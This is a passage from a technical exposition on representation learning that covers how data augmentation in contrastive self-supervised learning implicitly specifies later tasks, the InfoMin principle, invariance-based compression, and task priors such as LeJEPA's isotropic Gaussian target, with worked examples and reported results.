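A network can even learn to use the less predictive of two features. In another experiment, the inputs were strings of bits with an easy feature that a linear readout could extract and a hard one that required comparing bits. When the easy feature matched the label only 80% of the time and the hard one matched it 90% of the time, the network still relied on the easy one, and not even a nonlinear readout could recover the hard one well. This made the network less accurate on the original task than it could have been, and it could also reduce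 accuracy on future tasks that need the hard feature. The network was small and had only 256 training examples, so a larger network with more data might use the hard feature instead.

A feature can also look suppressed when it isn't. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to compute an easy feature and a hard one, with a separate output for each, until both outputs were almost always correct on new inputs. The easy feature still accounted for much more of the variation in the representation, even when the network had learned the hard one first. The two directions of greatest variation showed almost no trace of the hard feature, although the network was computing it correctly.

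## How data augmentation specifies a task without labels

In supervised training, the labels determine which features reduce the loss. Self-supervised learning trains an encoder on unlabelled data, and in many methods for images, data augmentation determines which features the encoder learns. Data augmentation alters the training images at random, for example by cropping them or changing their colours. Whoever chooses the alterations is in effect assuming that they won't change the answers to later tasks.

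### Matching two copies of a picture

Contrastive learning trains an encoder to recognise which altered copies come from the same image. Each round has four steps:

1. Take a batch of images and make two randomly altered copies of each. Researchers call these copies "views".
2. Compute a representation of every copy.
3. Score how similar each copy's representation is to those of several candidates: its partner and some copies of other images.
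4. Adjust the encoder to raise the partners' scores and lower the others. This pulls the representations of partners together and pushes those of different images apart.

For a copy v₁ with partner v₂, the standard loss is

L = −ln [exp h(v₁,v₂) / Σ exp h(v₁,v)]

where h is the similarity score and the sum runs over all the candidates v. With four candidates, if the partner scores 3 and the others score 0, the fraction is 0.87 and the loss is 0.14. An encoder that gave every image the same representation would have a loss of ln 4, or 1.39. If training only pulled partners together, that useless encoder would be ideal, because all partners would match perfectly.

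Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, relate the loss to mutual information. With K candidates, the mutual information between the two copies is at least ln K minus the average loss, in nats. Lowering the loss therefore means the representation keeps more of what one copy reveals about the other.

Suppose we alter our pictures by repainting the shape in a random colour. A red square in the top left corner might become a green square and a blue square, both still in that corner. We can't predict one copy's colour from the other's, so encoding colour doesn't help to match the copies, and it makes their representations less alike. Encoding shape and position does help, because both copies share them. An ideal encoder would keep shape and position and ignore colour, so its representations would work well for naming shapes but be useless for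 sorting by colour.

| Alteration | What the copies share | Bits shared | Best accuracy at naming the shape | The colour | The position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | everything | 9 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random colour | shape and position | 7 | 100% | 25% | 100% |
| Random position | shape and colour | 5 | 100% | 100% | 6.25% |
| Random colour and position | shape | 3 | 100% | 25% | 6.25% |
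| Random shape | colour and position | 6 | 12.5% | 100% | 100% |

Changing both colour and position sorts the 512 pictures into 8 groups of 64, one for each shape. Labelling the pictures by shape would produce the same groups and add only their names. The choice of alterations therefore picks out, without any labels, the 256 yes–no questions that depend only on shape from the 2⁵¹² possible yes–no questions about the pictures.

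Alterations can also leave a property unchanged some of the time. In *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026) analyse a version of the method in which the encoder has r uncorrelated features with equal variance. They prove that the best encoder keeps the r patterns that are most stable between copies. Suppose each copy always gets a random position, but a random colour only half the time. Both copies then keep the original colour a quarter of the time, so colour features have a correlation of 1/4 between copies, while shape features always agree. An encoder with 7 features keeps only shape (the eighth shape feature follows from the other seven), while one with 31 also has room for colour.

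Luthra and colleagues tested the theory on 40 yes–no attributes of celebrity photographs. They estimated the most stable patterns from altered copies, without labels, and measured how much of each attribute those patterns contained. For encoders pretrained on ImageNet, this was close to the amount in the full representation, with a median difference below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agreement was closer for encoders trained on the celebrity photographs, but it was almost guaranteed because the stable patterns made up nearly the whole representation.

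### The InfoMin principle

If we know the later task, we can ask which alterations are best for it. Tian and colleagues apply the definition of a minimal sufficient representation with one copy as the target for the other, so an encoder f is sufficient if I(f(v₁);v₂) = I(v₁;v₂). Their proposition assumes that the encoders for both copies are minimal and sufficient. For images x and a task with answer y, the best copies are then the ones that

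minimise I(v₁;v₂), subject to I(v₁;y) = I(v₂;y) = I(x;y)

and the resulting representation is minimal and sufficient for the task. In words, each copy should keep everything the image reveals about the answer, and the two copies should have as little else in common as possible. Tian and colleagues call this the InfoMin principle.

If the task is to name the shape, the best alteration in the table changes both colour and position, leaving only the 3 bits about shape. Changing just the colour leaves 4 unnecessary bits. Changing the shape breaks the constraint, because the altered copies no longer reveal the answer.

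The constraint is the only part of the principle that refers to the task, and without it the best copies would have nothing in common. Tian and colleagues saw a version of this problem when they trained a network to recombine an image's colour channels before splitting them into two views. When they trained the network only to reduce the information the views shared, it usually removed too much, and its results varied greatly from run to run. With red, green and blue channels as input, encoders trained on these views reached 82.4% accuracy, compared with 81.5% for encoders trained on the original channels. Using 5,000 labelled images to enforce the constraint raised accuracy to 86.0%.

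One experiment used videos of a handwritten digit moving across a photograph to show how the best views depend on the task. One view was a series of frames, and the other was a later frame altered to share only certain properties with the video. The encoder was then frozen, and linear readouts were fitted for three tasks.

| What the views share | Error naming the digit | Error classifying the background | Error locating the digit, in pixels |
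|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 3.95 |
| Digit and position | 14.5% | 88.9% | 13.7 |
| All three | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 |
| Trained with labels | 3.4% | 45.3% | 0.93 |

There are ten digits and ten kinds of background, so guessing gives an error of 90%. When the views shared only one property, the encoder did well on the task that needed that property. With one exception, it was close to guessing when it had to identify a digit or background that the views didn't share. The exception was the encoder trained on views that shared only position. It got the digit wrong only 57.9% of the time, so it must have kept some information that the views didn't share.

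More surprisingly, when the views shared the digit, its position and the background, the encoder captured little except the background. Tian and colleagues suggest that the background contains the most information, so the encoder can use it as a shortcut for matching the views. The proposition doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the encoder keeps everything the views share. Augmentation can prevent an encoder from relying on a property by altering it, but can't guarantee that the encoder will learn the properties left unchanged.

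### Information that only one copy has

The InfoMin principle helps only if someone knows the task when choosing the alterations. Wang and colleagues, whose example of a video and its soundtrack appeared earlier, calculate what happens if a later task T needs information that the copies don't share. They assume that the minimal sufficient representation z of v₁ contains only shared information, and prove that

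I(v₁;T) = I(z;T) + I(v₁;T|v₂)

The last term is the loss, the number of bits about the task that v₁ has and v₂ lacks. If v₁ is an original picture, v₂ is a copy repainted at random, and the task is to name the original colour, then v₁ has 2 bits about the answer and z has none. A sufficient representation that isn't minimal may do better, because it can keep some of the colour.

This doesn't contradict Tian and colleagues. Both copies come from the image x, so v₁ can't add anything to what x reveals about the task. If v₂ satisfies their constraint, the loss is therefore zero:

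I(v₁;T|v₂) ≤ I(x;T|v₂) = I(x;T) − I(v₂;T) = 0

The InfoMin proposition applies when we know the task and can make copies that each keep all the information the task requires. The theorem of Wang and colleagues matters when a later task depends on something the alterations have changed. In both cases, the exact results hold only if training produces a minimal sufficient representation, and the digit experiment shows that it may not.

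Wang and colleagues propose training the encoder to keep more information about its input, for example by also requiring a second network to reconstruct the image from the representation. They tried this with SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, and fitted linear readouts:

| Training images | Test | SimCLR | SimCLR with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 85.8% | 85.8% |
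| CIFAR-10 | Flowers | 42.8% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | 92.4% | 95.8% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 61.0% | 61.6% |
| ImageNet | Flowers | 93.5% | 94.5% |
| ImageNet | Traffic signs | 95.3% | 96.5% |

Reconstruction helped more on new tasks than on the original one, as we would expect from the theorem. The gains were smaller after training on ImageNet, where there was less room for improvement. The results support the theorem only indirectly, because a linear readout can't show whether SimCLR had lost the information or kept it in a form that is hard to read linearly. Wang and colleagues also warn that reconstruction can add irrelevant detail, which would increase the number of labels later tasks need.

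Another approach is to make the encoder record how the two copies differ. *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (2021) adds the task of predicting the difference between the alterations made to each copy, such as how far apart their crops are. This consistently improved accuracy on later tasks.

### How many bits a set of invariant tasks needs

We may not know the later tasks but still be confident that they all ignore certain changes. Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021), in *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, worked out how much information an encoder has to keep in this case. They treat two inputs as equivalent if the inputs differ only in ways the tasks ignore. A task is invariant if equivalent inputs always have the same probability of each answer. A maximal invariant M is a function that gives two inputs the same value if and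 only if they are equivalent.

For example, suppose the inputs are arrows drawn from a fixed point and all the tasks ignore rotation. The length of the arrow is a maximal invariant, since two arrows have the same length exactly when we can rotate one into the other. Whether an arrow is longer than 1 is also invariant, but it isn't maximal, because it gives the same answer for arrows of lengths 2 and 3, which some invariant task may need to tell apart.

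The theorem gives the smallest number of bits an encoder can keep if no invariant task may lose more than δ bits compared with using the original input:

Rate(δ) = H[M(X)] − δ

This holds for any δ between 0 and H[M(X)], and above that the encoder needs no bits. The loss is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the best possible readout assigns to the correct answer. Suppose an arrow has one of 4 lengths and one of 16 directions, all equally likely. Encoding the whole arrow takes 6 bits, but encoding its length takes only 2, which is enough for perfect prediction on every task that ignores rotation. If we can tolerate a loss of half a bit, 1.5 bits are enough.

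The argument has three parts:

1. Predicting M(X) is itself an invariant task. The representation must therefore leave at most δ bits of uncertainty about M(X), so it has to carry at least H[M(X)] − δ bits.
2. No other invariant task is more demanding. Anyone who knows M(X) can predict the answer to any of them as well as from the original input, so losing δ bits about M(X) can't cost more than δ bits on another task.
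3. An encoder can reach the minimum by sometimes leaving its output blank. If it outputs the arrow's length three quarters of the time, it carries 1.5 bits on average and loses 0.5.

Fisher's coin tosses are another example. If none of the tasks depend on the order of the tosses, the number of heads is a maximal invariant. For ten fair tosses, its entropy is about 2.7 bits, compared with 10 for the full sequence.

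Like sufficiency, maximal invariance leaves the format open. The length, its square and an arbitrary code number for each length are all maximal invariants.

Dubois and colleagues used the theory to build an image compressor. They started with CLIP, a network trained to match 400 million images with their captions. The caption acts as an altered copy of the image, so CLIP should mostly keep what a detailed caption would mention. They froze CLIP and used a separate set of images to train a compressor for its output.

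An average ImageNet photograph took about 1,350 bits, 1,104 times fewer than the 1.49 million it took as a JPEG at the quality normally used to store the dataset. A classifier trained on the compressed representations was right 76.3% of the time, compared with 76.1% for a strong supervised model using the original images.

The comparison with JPEG exaggerates the reduction, because JPEG preserves what people can see, not just what a classifier needs. CLIP's own output takes about 15,200 bits, so the added compressor accounts for a factor of only 11. On the much smaller images of CIFAR-10, the reduction relative to JPEG was a factor of 7. If ImageNet classification were the only task, we could store the predicted class in about 10 bits. The other 1,340 bits let the same representation be used for other tasks, such as recognising foods and breeds of pet. They may not be enough for every task.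 Dubois and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to outline the objects in an image from a representation that keeps only what captions mention.

They also compared CLIP with SimCLR, a network of the same design trained with ordinary image alterations. Both were about 63% accurate on ImageNet after compression. At identifying car models, CLIP scored 68.0% and SimCLR 29.6%, but on CIFAR-10, CLIP scored 65.5% and SimCLR 78.6%, so neither network was better for every task. The alterations may not explain the whole difference, because the networks had learned from different images.

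### Different tasks favour different alterations

Keeping the training images the same and varying only the alterations gives a cleaner test of whether self-supervised learning is task-free. In *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, Ericsson and Gouk (2021) trained three encoders on ImageNet with the same contrastive method. The first used spatial alterations (cropping and flipping), the second used changes in appearance (colour, greyscale and blur), and the third used the standard combination of both.

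| Task | Untrained network | Spatial | Appearance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | 25% | 65% | 57% | 87% |
| Recognising flowers | 21% | 74% | 20% | 83% |
| Locating facial features, first dataset | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Locating facial features, second dataset | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Estimating body pose | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

The first two rows give accuracy, and the others give the share of variance explained. The standard combination was best for recognition but much worse than appearance changes alone at locating facial features in the first dataset. On that task, the encoder trained with spatial alterations did worse than an untrained network. The encoder trained with appearance changes was no better than an untrained network at recognising flowers. We wouldn't expect the ranking to change so much from task to task if these methods were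 task-free.

The encoders kept some information about the properties that the alterations changed. In computer-generated scenes, a flexible readout could explain 93% of the variance in an object's colour from the spatial encoder's features and 56% from the appearance encoder's. It could still explain 88% of the variance in the background's colour from the appearance encoder's features. Alterations are therefore better described as making a property harder to recover than as removing it.

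The flower results also show that changing colour must have some purpose besides teaching an encoder to ignore it. Colour helps to identify flowers, yet adding appearance changes to the spatial ones raised accuracy from 74% to 83%. *Feature Dropout* (2022) points out that if researchers only wanted an encoder to ignore colour, they could convert every image to greyscale.

One explanation is that changing the colours blocks a shortcut. Two crops of the same photograph usually have similar colours, so an encoder could match them by colour without learning anything about the objects. *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance* (2026) describes this problem for weak alterations in general, where an encoder can satisfy the objective by encoding low-level statistics of the image. Colour changes would then help in the same way as removing the shared background did in the digit experiment,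 by making one property less reliable so that the encoder has to learn others.

The same augmentation can help some categories in a dataset and harm others. *Rethinking the Augmentation Module in Contrastive Learning* (2022) reports that changing colours helps with most ImageNet categories but harms the features learned for flowers, while rotation has the opposite effect. This seems to conflict with the flower results of Ericsson and Gouk, but they tested several appearance changes together, so their experiment can't isolate the effect of colour.

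Combining encoders can reduce the dependence on a single set of alterations. When Ericsson and Gouk joined the features of all three encoders, the score on the first set of faces was 0.65, compared with 0.52 for the joined features of three encoders trained separately with the standard alterations. Accuracy at recognising objects was 86%, only 1 point lower than with the joined standard encoders. The features from all three encoders work on more tasks because they come from different assumptions about what to ignore.

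### Training with fewer hand-chosen alterations

Some larger models work well with very few alterations, which seems to weaken the case that alterations specify the task. In *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024) tested this by comparing four sets of alterations on DINOv2, a Meta image model that learns by matching its outputs on different crops of an image. All the versions in the table also hid some patches of the image and trained the network to predict the features of those patches.

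| Alterations | ImageNet | Traffic signs | Logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set, including colour changes, blur and flipping | 84.4% | 80.3% | 80.1% |
| Full set, with the same colour changes and blur for every crop of an image | 84.0% | 78.9% | 78.2% |
| Cropping and random resizing | 83.5% | 76.3% | 80.8% |
| Cropping only | 83.4% | 85.1% | 76.9% |

The ImageNet column is for models trained on 142 million images, and the other two are for models trained on the smaller ImageNet-22k. With the larger dataset, removing every hand-chosen alteration except cropping lowered the ImageNet score by only 1 point.

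The second row helps explain why. Giving every crop of an image the same colour changes still adds variety to the training data, but it no longer rewards the encoder for ignoring colour. On ImageNet, an encoder trained this way scored 1.3 points below one trained with the full set of alterations when both were trained on the original ImageNet, and 0.4 points below when both were trained on 142 million images. Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that alterations help mainly by adding variety, which a large enough dataset already has plenty of, and less by enforcing invariance.

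Earlier studies had found much larger losses. On ImageNet, SimCLR lost 27.6 points when researchers kept only cropping and resizing. Moutakanni and colleagues think the small datasets and models in those studies, along with the training settings, partly explain the losses. A crop-only model they trained on the original ImageNet reached only about 46% accuracy with settings meant for larger datasets, but 73.5% with suitable settings.

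These results show that a good encoder doesn't need an engineer to list colour, blur and flipping as irrelevant, though it may still need assumptions about later tasks. Switching from the full set of augmentations to cropping alone raised accuracy on traffic signs by 4.8 points and lowered it on logos by 3.2. Flipping can reverse the meaning of a sign, but removing it doesn't by itself explain the gain on traffic signs. The version with cropping and resizing didn't flip images either, and it was the worst of the four on signs. Accuracy improved only when the researchers also stopped resizing the crops.

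The remaining assumption could come from either masking or cropping. Masking hides patches of the image, which favours features that can be predicted from the visible parts. It can't be the main source of the assumption, because removing it from the crop-only model lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 83.4% to 82.1%.

Cropping seems to matter much more. In a smaller experiment with a different method, *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026) found that cropping alone gave 55.3% accuracy on ImageNet. Removing it from the full set of alterations reduced accuracy from 70.7% to 33.8%. Hiding part of one copy, with no other alteration, gave 46.8%, more than using all the non-spatial alterations together.

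Cropping builds in the assumptions that different parts of a photograph belong together and that an object's place in the frame doesn't matter. This suits object recognition, but not every task. In our pictures, for example, a crop makes it harder to tell where the shape was and may leave out the shape altogether. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (2025), cropping teaches encoders to handle partly hidden objects, but harms performance on tasks that require recognising an object from different viewpoints.

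Whether two crops show the same thing also depends on the photographs. Lao (2026) argues in *Position* that unlabelled images still contain human supervision, because photographers tend to centre a single object and the people who build datasets choose which photographs to include. An image search for "tiger" mostly returns centred animals in standard poses. Crops of such photographs usually show parts of the same object, but crops of a street scene may show different objects, and a microscope image may have no main object.

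One objection is that every learning system depends on human choices, so there is little point in distinguishing learning with labels from learning without them. Lao agrees that assumptions are unavoidable and often useful, but thinks researchers should state them because they determine where a method is likely to work. Some assumptions come from geometry or motion rather than human preferences. For example, a network can learn to separate objects in a video because the objects move independently.

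Lao compares models from the DINO family trained on different amounts of data as evidence that the choice of images matters. Their accuracy on ImageNet improved as the number of object-centred images grew, but fell when the extra images were more general. ImageNet photographs are mostly centred on one object, so this test favours models trained on similar photographs. The more general images may not have made the models worse at other tasks, such as understanding a crowded street.

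## Choosing and scoring features for unknown tasks

Anyone who chooses alterations or training images makes assumptions about later tasks, usually without writing them down. Decision theory offers two ways to state these assumptions. We can list the possible tasks and choose the representation with the best worst-case performance across them. Or we can assign the tasks probabilities, called a task prior, and choose the representation with the best average performance, weighted by those probabilities.

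The worst-case and average rules can disagree. Suppose an encoder for our pictures can keep only one property, and the later task will be to name either the shape or the colour. With the shape encoder, we can name the colour correctly 25% of the time. With the colour encoder, we can name the shape correctly 12.5% of the time. We therefore choose the shape encoder under the worst-case rule, but the colour encoder under the average rule whenever the probability of the shape task is below 46%. The worst-case rule needs no probabilities, but it is very sensitive to the list of tasks. If we add naming the position to the list, we choose the position encoder, because its worst score is 12.5%, while the other two give the correct position only 6.25% of the time.

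### Equal spread in every direction

*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) argues that when the task is unknown, the representations of a large set of images should follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution. This distribution has a bell curve of the same width in every direction and no correlation between directions.

The paper's training method, also called LeJEPA, trains an encoder so that the representations of altered copies of an image predict one another. To stop the encoder from giving every image the same representation, the method adds a penalty called SIGReg, which projects a batch of representations onto random directions and compares the resulting numbers for each direction with a standard bell curve. This tests whether the representations follow an isotropic Gaussian, because a distribution is an isotropic Gaussian exactly when its projections in all directions are standard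 bell curves.

Two lemmas about linear readouts and a theorem about nonlinear ones support this target. In the lemmas, the features vary along K uncorrelated directions with variances v₁ to v_K, and the total variance is fixed.

The first lemma shows that, under ridge regression, unequal variances are always worse for some task than equal variances with the same average. Ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. This shrinks the weights, so the readout underestimates its target even with unlimited data. If the target depends only on direction k, which has variance v_k, the readout misses a fraction λ/(v_k + λ) of it. When the variances are unequal, the smallest is below the average, so the readout misses more of a target along that direction than it would if the variances were equal.

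The second lemma assumes noisy labels and no penalty. The fitted weights then differ from one training set to the next, and their total variance is proportional to

1/v₁ + 1/v₂ + … + 1/v_K

which is smallest when the variances are equal. With two directions, variances of 1.8 and 0.2 give a sum of 5.56, while 1 and 1 give 2. But this is the variance of the weights, not of the predictions. The weight on the weak direction is less certain, but it multiplies a feature that varies less, and the two effects cancel exactly. Rescaling the features never changes the predictions of an unpenalised least-squares readout, so this lemma gives no reason to expect better predictions from equal variances.

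### Two directions and a ridge penalty

To see how much the first lemma matters, take two features with a total variance of 2 and a ridge readout with λ = 0.2, where the penalty is added to the average squared error. There are so many noise-free examples that shrinkage is the only source of error. The target has a variance of 1 and depends on one feature. The squared bias is then (λ/(v + λ))²:

| Variances | Target on the first direction | Target on the second direction | Average of the two |
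|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.028 |

Equal variances are much better in the worst case, and also better on average if the target is equally likely to lie on either direction. The unequal variances are better on average only if the target lies on the strong direction more than about 93% of the time.

We can also work out the best variances for any given prior:

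| Chance that the target is on the first direction | Best variances | Average squared bias with the best variances | With 1 and 1 | With 1.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.130 |
| 80% | 1.27 and 0.73 | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.058 |
| 95% | 1.55 and 0.45 | 0.017 | 0.028 | 0.022 |
| 100% | 2.00 and 0.00 | 0.008 | 0.028 | 0.010 |

Equal variances are optimal only when the prior is even, but they are nearly as good as the best choice when it is moderately uneven. They are a sensible choice if you know almost nothing about the tasks, but a poor one if you know a lot.

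The size of these effects depends on the penalty. With λ = 0.002, every squared bias in the first table would be below 0.0001. A user can also estimate the variances without labels and rescale the features to equal variance before fitting the readout, which removes the disadvantage of an encoder with unequal variances.

### The theorem about nearest neighbours

A linear readout responds only to variances and correlations, so it can't distinguish a Gaussian from any other distribution with the same ones. To single out the Gaussian, Balestriero and LeCun turn to a readout that averages the labels of all the stored examples within a distance r of a new one. Let p be the density of the representations and η the function that gives the correct answer at each point z. For small r, the bias at z is approximately

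r²/(K + 2) × (∇η · ∇log p + ½Δη)

The first term in the brackets appears because the neighbours are unevenly placed. If the representations are denser to the left of z, most of its neighbours are on the left, and the prediction is biased towards their labels. The second term comes from the curvature of η.

The theorem then averages over tasks. It assumes that the slope ∇η has an average of zero and is equally strong in every direction, everywhere in the space. Under this prior, the average square of the first term is proportional to the Fisher information of the density:

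J(p) = ∫ |∇log p|² p dz

The rest of the proof takes two steps:

1. For given variances, J(p) is at least 1/v₁ + … + 1/v_K, and only a Gaussian reaches that minimum.
2. For a given total variance, this sum is smallest when all the variances are equal.

The isotropic Gaussian is therefore the only distribution that minimises J(p). A similar result covers readouts that give closer neighbours more weight. For these readouts, J(p) appears in an upper bound on the bias over all tasks with limited slope and curvature, so minimising J(p) doesn't guarantee the smallest bias.

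The theorem also needs conditions on the curvature term, which is as large as the slope term for small r. If curvature and slope are correlated, their product can affect which density is best. The proof removes this product by assuming that the two are uncorrelated.

The assumption that tasks change equally fast everywhere is more questionable. Suppose photographs of cats and dogs form two clusters. The answer to "is this a cat?" changes in the gap between the clusters and hardly at all inside them. Under the prior, however, the expected change is the same inside a cluster as in the gap. Tight clusters have high Fisher information, so they score worse under the theorem, even though they help when the new task has the same classes.

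The prior also treats all the encoder's directions equally, and what those directions represent depends on training. If training on randomly repainted pictures taught the encoder to ignore colour, for example, the prior gives questions about colour almost no weight. The prior is much narrower than the uniform average in the no-free-lunch theorem, because it covers only smooth functions of the information the encoder keeps.

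Balestriero and LeCun compared LeJEPA with I-JEPA, an earlier method of the same family, by fitting linear readouts to eight other datasets. The LeJEPA network had half as many parameters and trained for a third as many epochs. When the readouts were trained on all the labels, LeJEPA averaged 79.5% and I-JEPA 78.5%. LeJEPA did better on five datasets, including textures (78.3% to 73.3%), and worse on three, including CIFAR-100 (83.7% to 86.4%). The two methods differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of equal spread.

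### Are LeJEPA's features isotropic, and should they be?

Das and Chaudhari (November 2026) tested this directly in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*. They first argue that SIGReg doesn't enforce the isotropy it targets. They confined batches of 256 representations to 48 of 64 dimensions and adjusted them to score as Gaussian as possible under SIGReg. Its statistical test accepted every batch as isotropic, along with 90% of the batches confined to 32 dimensions. More random directions didn't help, but larger batches did.

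Trained encoders showed the same weakness. Das and Chaudhari measured the evenness of the variances v by the participation ratio, (Σv)²/Σv², which is 2 for variances of 1 and 1 but only 1.22 for 1.8 and 0.2. For a 64-dimensional LeJEPA encoder trained on small photographs, the ratio was still only 40 out of a possible 64 at the end of training.

The second objection is that equal spread is best only in the worst case, while natural tasks have structure that can favour some directions. This is correct about the first lemma, but it doesn't account for the theorem about nearest neighbours, which concerns an average. In the ridge example, equal spread also did better on average unless the tasks were very concentrated. The objection would be decisive if real tasks were that concentrated, but the mathematics can't establish whether they are.

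The third objection is about the length of each representation, meaning its distance from the origin. In an isotropic Gaussian, length and direction are independent, but the part of LeJEPA that matches altered copies favours a link between them. If all copies of image i have length ρᵢ, and their directions disagree by an amount Dᵢ, the matching loss is proportional to the sum of ρᵢ²Dᵢ. Suppose two images have disagreements of 1 and 4, and the available lengths are 1 and 2. The sum is 4 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 8 if the image with less disagreement gets the greater length, and 1 × 1 + 4 × 4 = 17 if it gets the smaller one. Training therefore gives shorter representations to ambiguous images, whose copies disagree more. Ambiguous images tend to lie in directions between classes, so length becomes dependent on direction.

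Das and Chaudhari designed a stronger penalty with separate terms for length, direction and the independence of the two. They compared three versions of the training method on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, using linear readouts:

| Penalty | Accuracy | Dependence between length and direction |
|---|---|---|
| SIGReg | 78.92% | 86.8 |
| Length, direction and independence | 79.98% | 18.7 |
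| Length and direction only | 81.00% | 114.7 |

Enforcing the isotropic Gaussian more strictly raised accuracy by about 1 point, and dropping the independence requirement raised it by another. These results are therefore evidence against the full Gaussian target, but not against equal variances. In the experiment with 64 dimensions, the penalty without the independence term gave a participation ratio of 49 to 53, so it spread the variance more evenly than SIGReg did. Das and Chaudhari also prove that any representation meeting their two remaining conditions must have nearly equal spread in every direction. With 256 dimensions, the average squared value in each direction must be within 0.125 of 1, which rules out values such as 1.8 and 0.2.

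The link between length and direction was also useful. In one of their encoders, a linear readout correctly classified 76.7% of all ImageNet test photographs, but 91.8% of the tenth with the longest representations. Length can therefore serve as a measure of confidence. If the representations followed a strictly isotropic Gaussian, their length would be independent of what the image shows.

PolarReg, the final version of the method, still wasn't the best on every task. After 100 epochs of training with networks of the same design, it was more accurate than LeJEPA at identifying car models (66.3% to 57.3%) but less accurate at identifying flowers (86.2% to 91.2%).

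### Writing the task prior into the formula

If the best spread depends on the tasks, the prior can go into the formula as something the user sets. Bai, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *MM-LeJEPA*, did this in October 2026 for encoders that handle sound and video together. They describe the prior by a matrix W, the average of ∇η∇ηᵀ over tasks. Its diagonal entries measure how strongly the tasks respond to each direction, and the others measure whether responses to different directions go together. The quantity to minimise becomes

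J_W(p) = ∫ (∇log p)ᵀ W (∇log p) p dz

If W is the same in every direction, this is LeJEPA's criterion. For any other W, with the total variance fixed, the best distribution is still a Gaussian, but its covariance matrix is proportional to the square root of W. If the average squared slope of the tasks is four times as large along one of two directions as along the other, the best variances are 1.33 and 0.67, close to the 1.27 and 0.73 that were best for the ridge readout when the odds were four to one.

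Audio and video give W a particular structure. We can often recognise a guitar from either its sound or its appearance, so a task that depends on the guitar responds to both parts of the representation. Recognising speech in the background requires information from the audio, while recognising the colour of someone's shirt requires information from the video. Bai and colleagues model tasks as a mixture of these two kinds, shared and separate. Under their assumptions, the audio and video parts should each have an isotropic Gaussian distribution, with a correlation ρ between matching directions. If the tasks' responses to matching directions have a correlation of 0.6, the formula gives ρ = 1/3. If no task uses shared content, ρ is zero.

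LeJEPA's original target would penalise this correlation, although it reflects content that some tasks need. The new method gave competitive results on public audio-visual benchmarks. But it doesn't discover the prior, so the user has to choose ρ and thereby assume how much later tasks will depend on content that sound and video share.

### A probability for every labelling

LeJEPA's prior covers smooth functions of a representation. *taskpriors* (Patel and Balestriero, 2025) instead defines a prior over ways to label a fixed set of images and uses it to score existing encoders.

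They describe a labelling by a table G, in which Gᵢⱼ is 1 if images i and j have the same label and 0 otherwise. They also take a kernel K from an existing model, with Kᵢⱼ as the similarity of images i and j. The probability of a labelling is

P(G) ∝ exp(Σ GᵢⱼKᵢⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all pairs. This is a Gibbs distribution, a form borrowed from physics, and T is its temperature. Labellings that put similar images in the same class are more probable, especially at low temperatures. If the entries of G can vary independently, the probability that images i and j share a label is

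P(Gᵢⱼ = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Kᵢⱼ/T))

With T = 0.01, a pair with a similarity of 0.02 shares a label 88% of the time, and a pair with a similarity of −0.02 shares one 12% of the time.

To score another encoder with kernel M, Patel and Balestriero add up its similarities over all the pairs that share a label. The average of this score over the whole prior has a simple formula:

average score = Σ Mᵢⱼ / (1 + exp(−Kᵢⱼ/T))

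The variance has a similar formula, so scoring a representation requires neither labels nor a trained readout. The choice of score comes from the paper's proof that the squared error of the best linear readout depends on the labels only through G. But that proof uses a rescaled kernel in which all directions count equally, while the experiments use ordinary similarities. In the experiments, the scores correlated with the accuracy of linear readouts, though not perfectly.

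At a very high temperature, every pair shares a label with probability 1/2. The entries of a centred kernel add up to zero, so every encoder has an average score of zero. This is the uniform average of the no-free-lunch theorem again. A lower temperature can separate the encoders only because K makes some tasks more likely than others.

The choice of K can decide the result completely. Take four pictures: a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle. The colour encoder gives a pair a similarity of 1 if the colours match and −1 if they don't, and the shape encoder does the same for shapes. With T = 1, the average scores are:

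| Source of the prior | Colour encoder | Shape encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Colour encoder | 3.70 | 0 |
| Shape encoder | 0 | 3.70 |

Each encoder wins under its own prior, although the two are equally informative about the pictures.

In their main experiment, Patel and Balestriero scored a selection of image models on 8,192 photographs, with K taken from EfficientNet-B5. EfficientNet came first, ahead of more modern designs. But when they varied the source of the prior, models generally scored higher on average with a prior from their own kernel, so the prior in the main experiment favoured EfficientNet. EfficientNet might also lead under priors from other models, but this ranking is weak evidence that it has the best features for tasks in general.

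Their framework offers a partial remedy. Multiplying two of these priors is the same as adding their kernels, so a user can combine several models and depend less on any one of them. The kernel can also come from self-supervised learning, by treating the altered copies of each image as a separate class, in which case the choice of alterations determines the prior.

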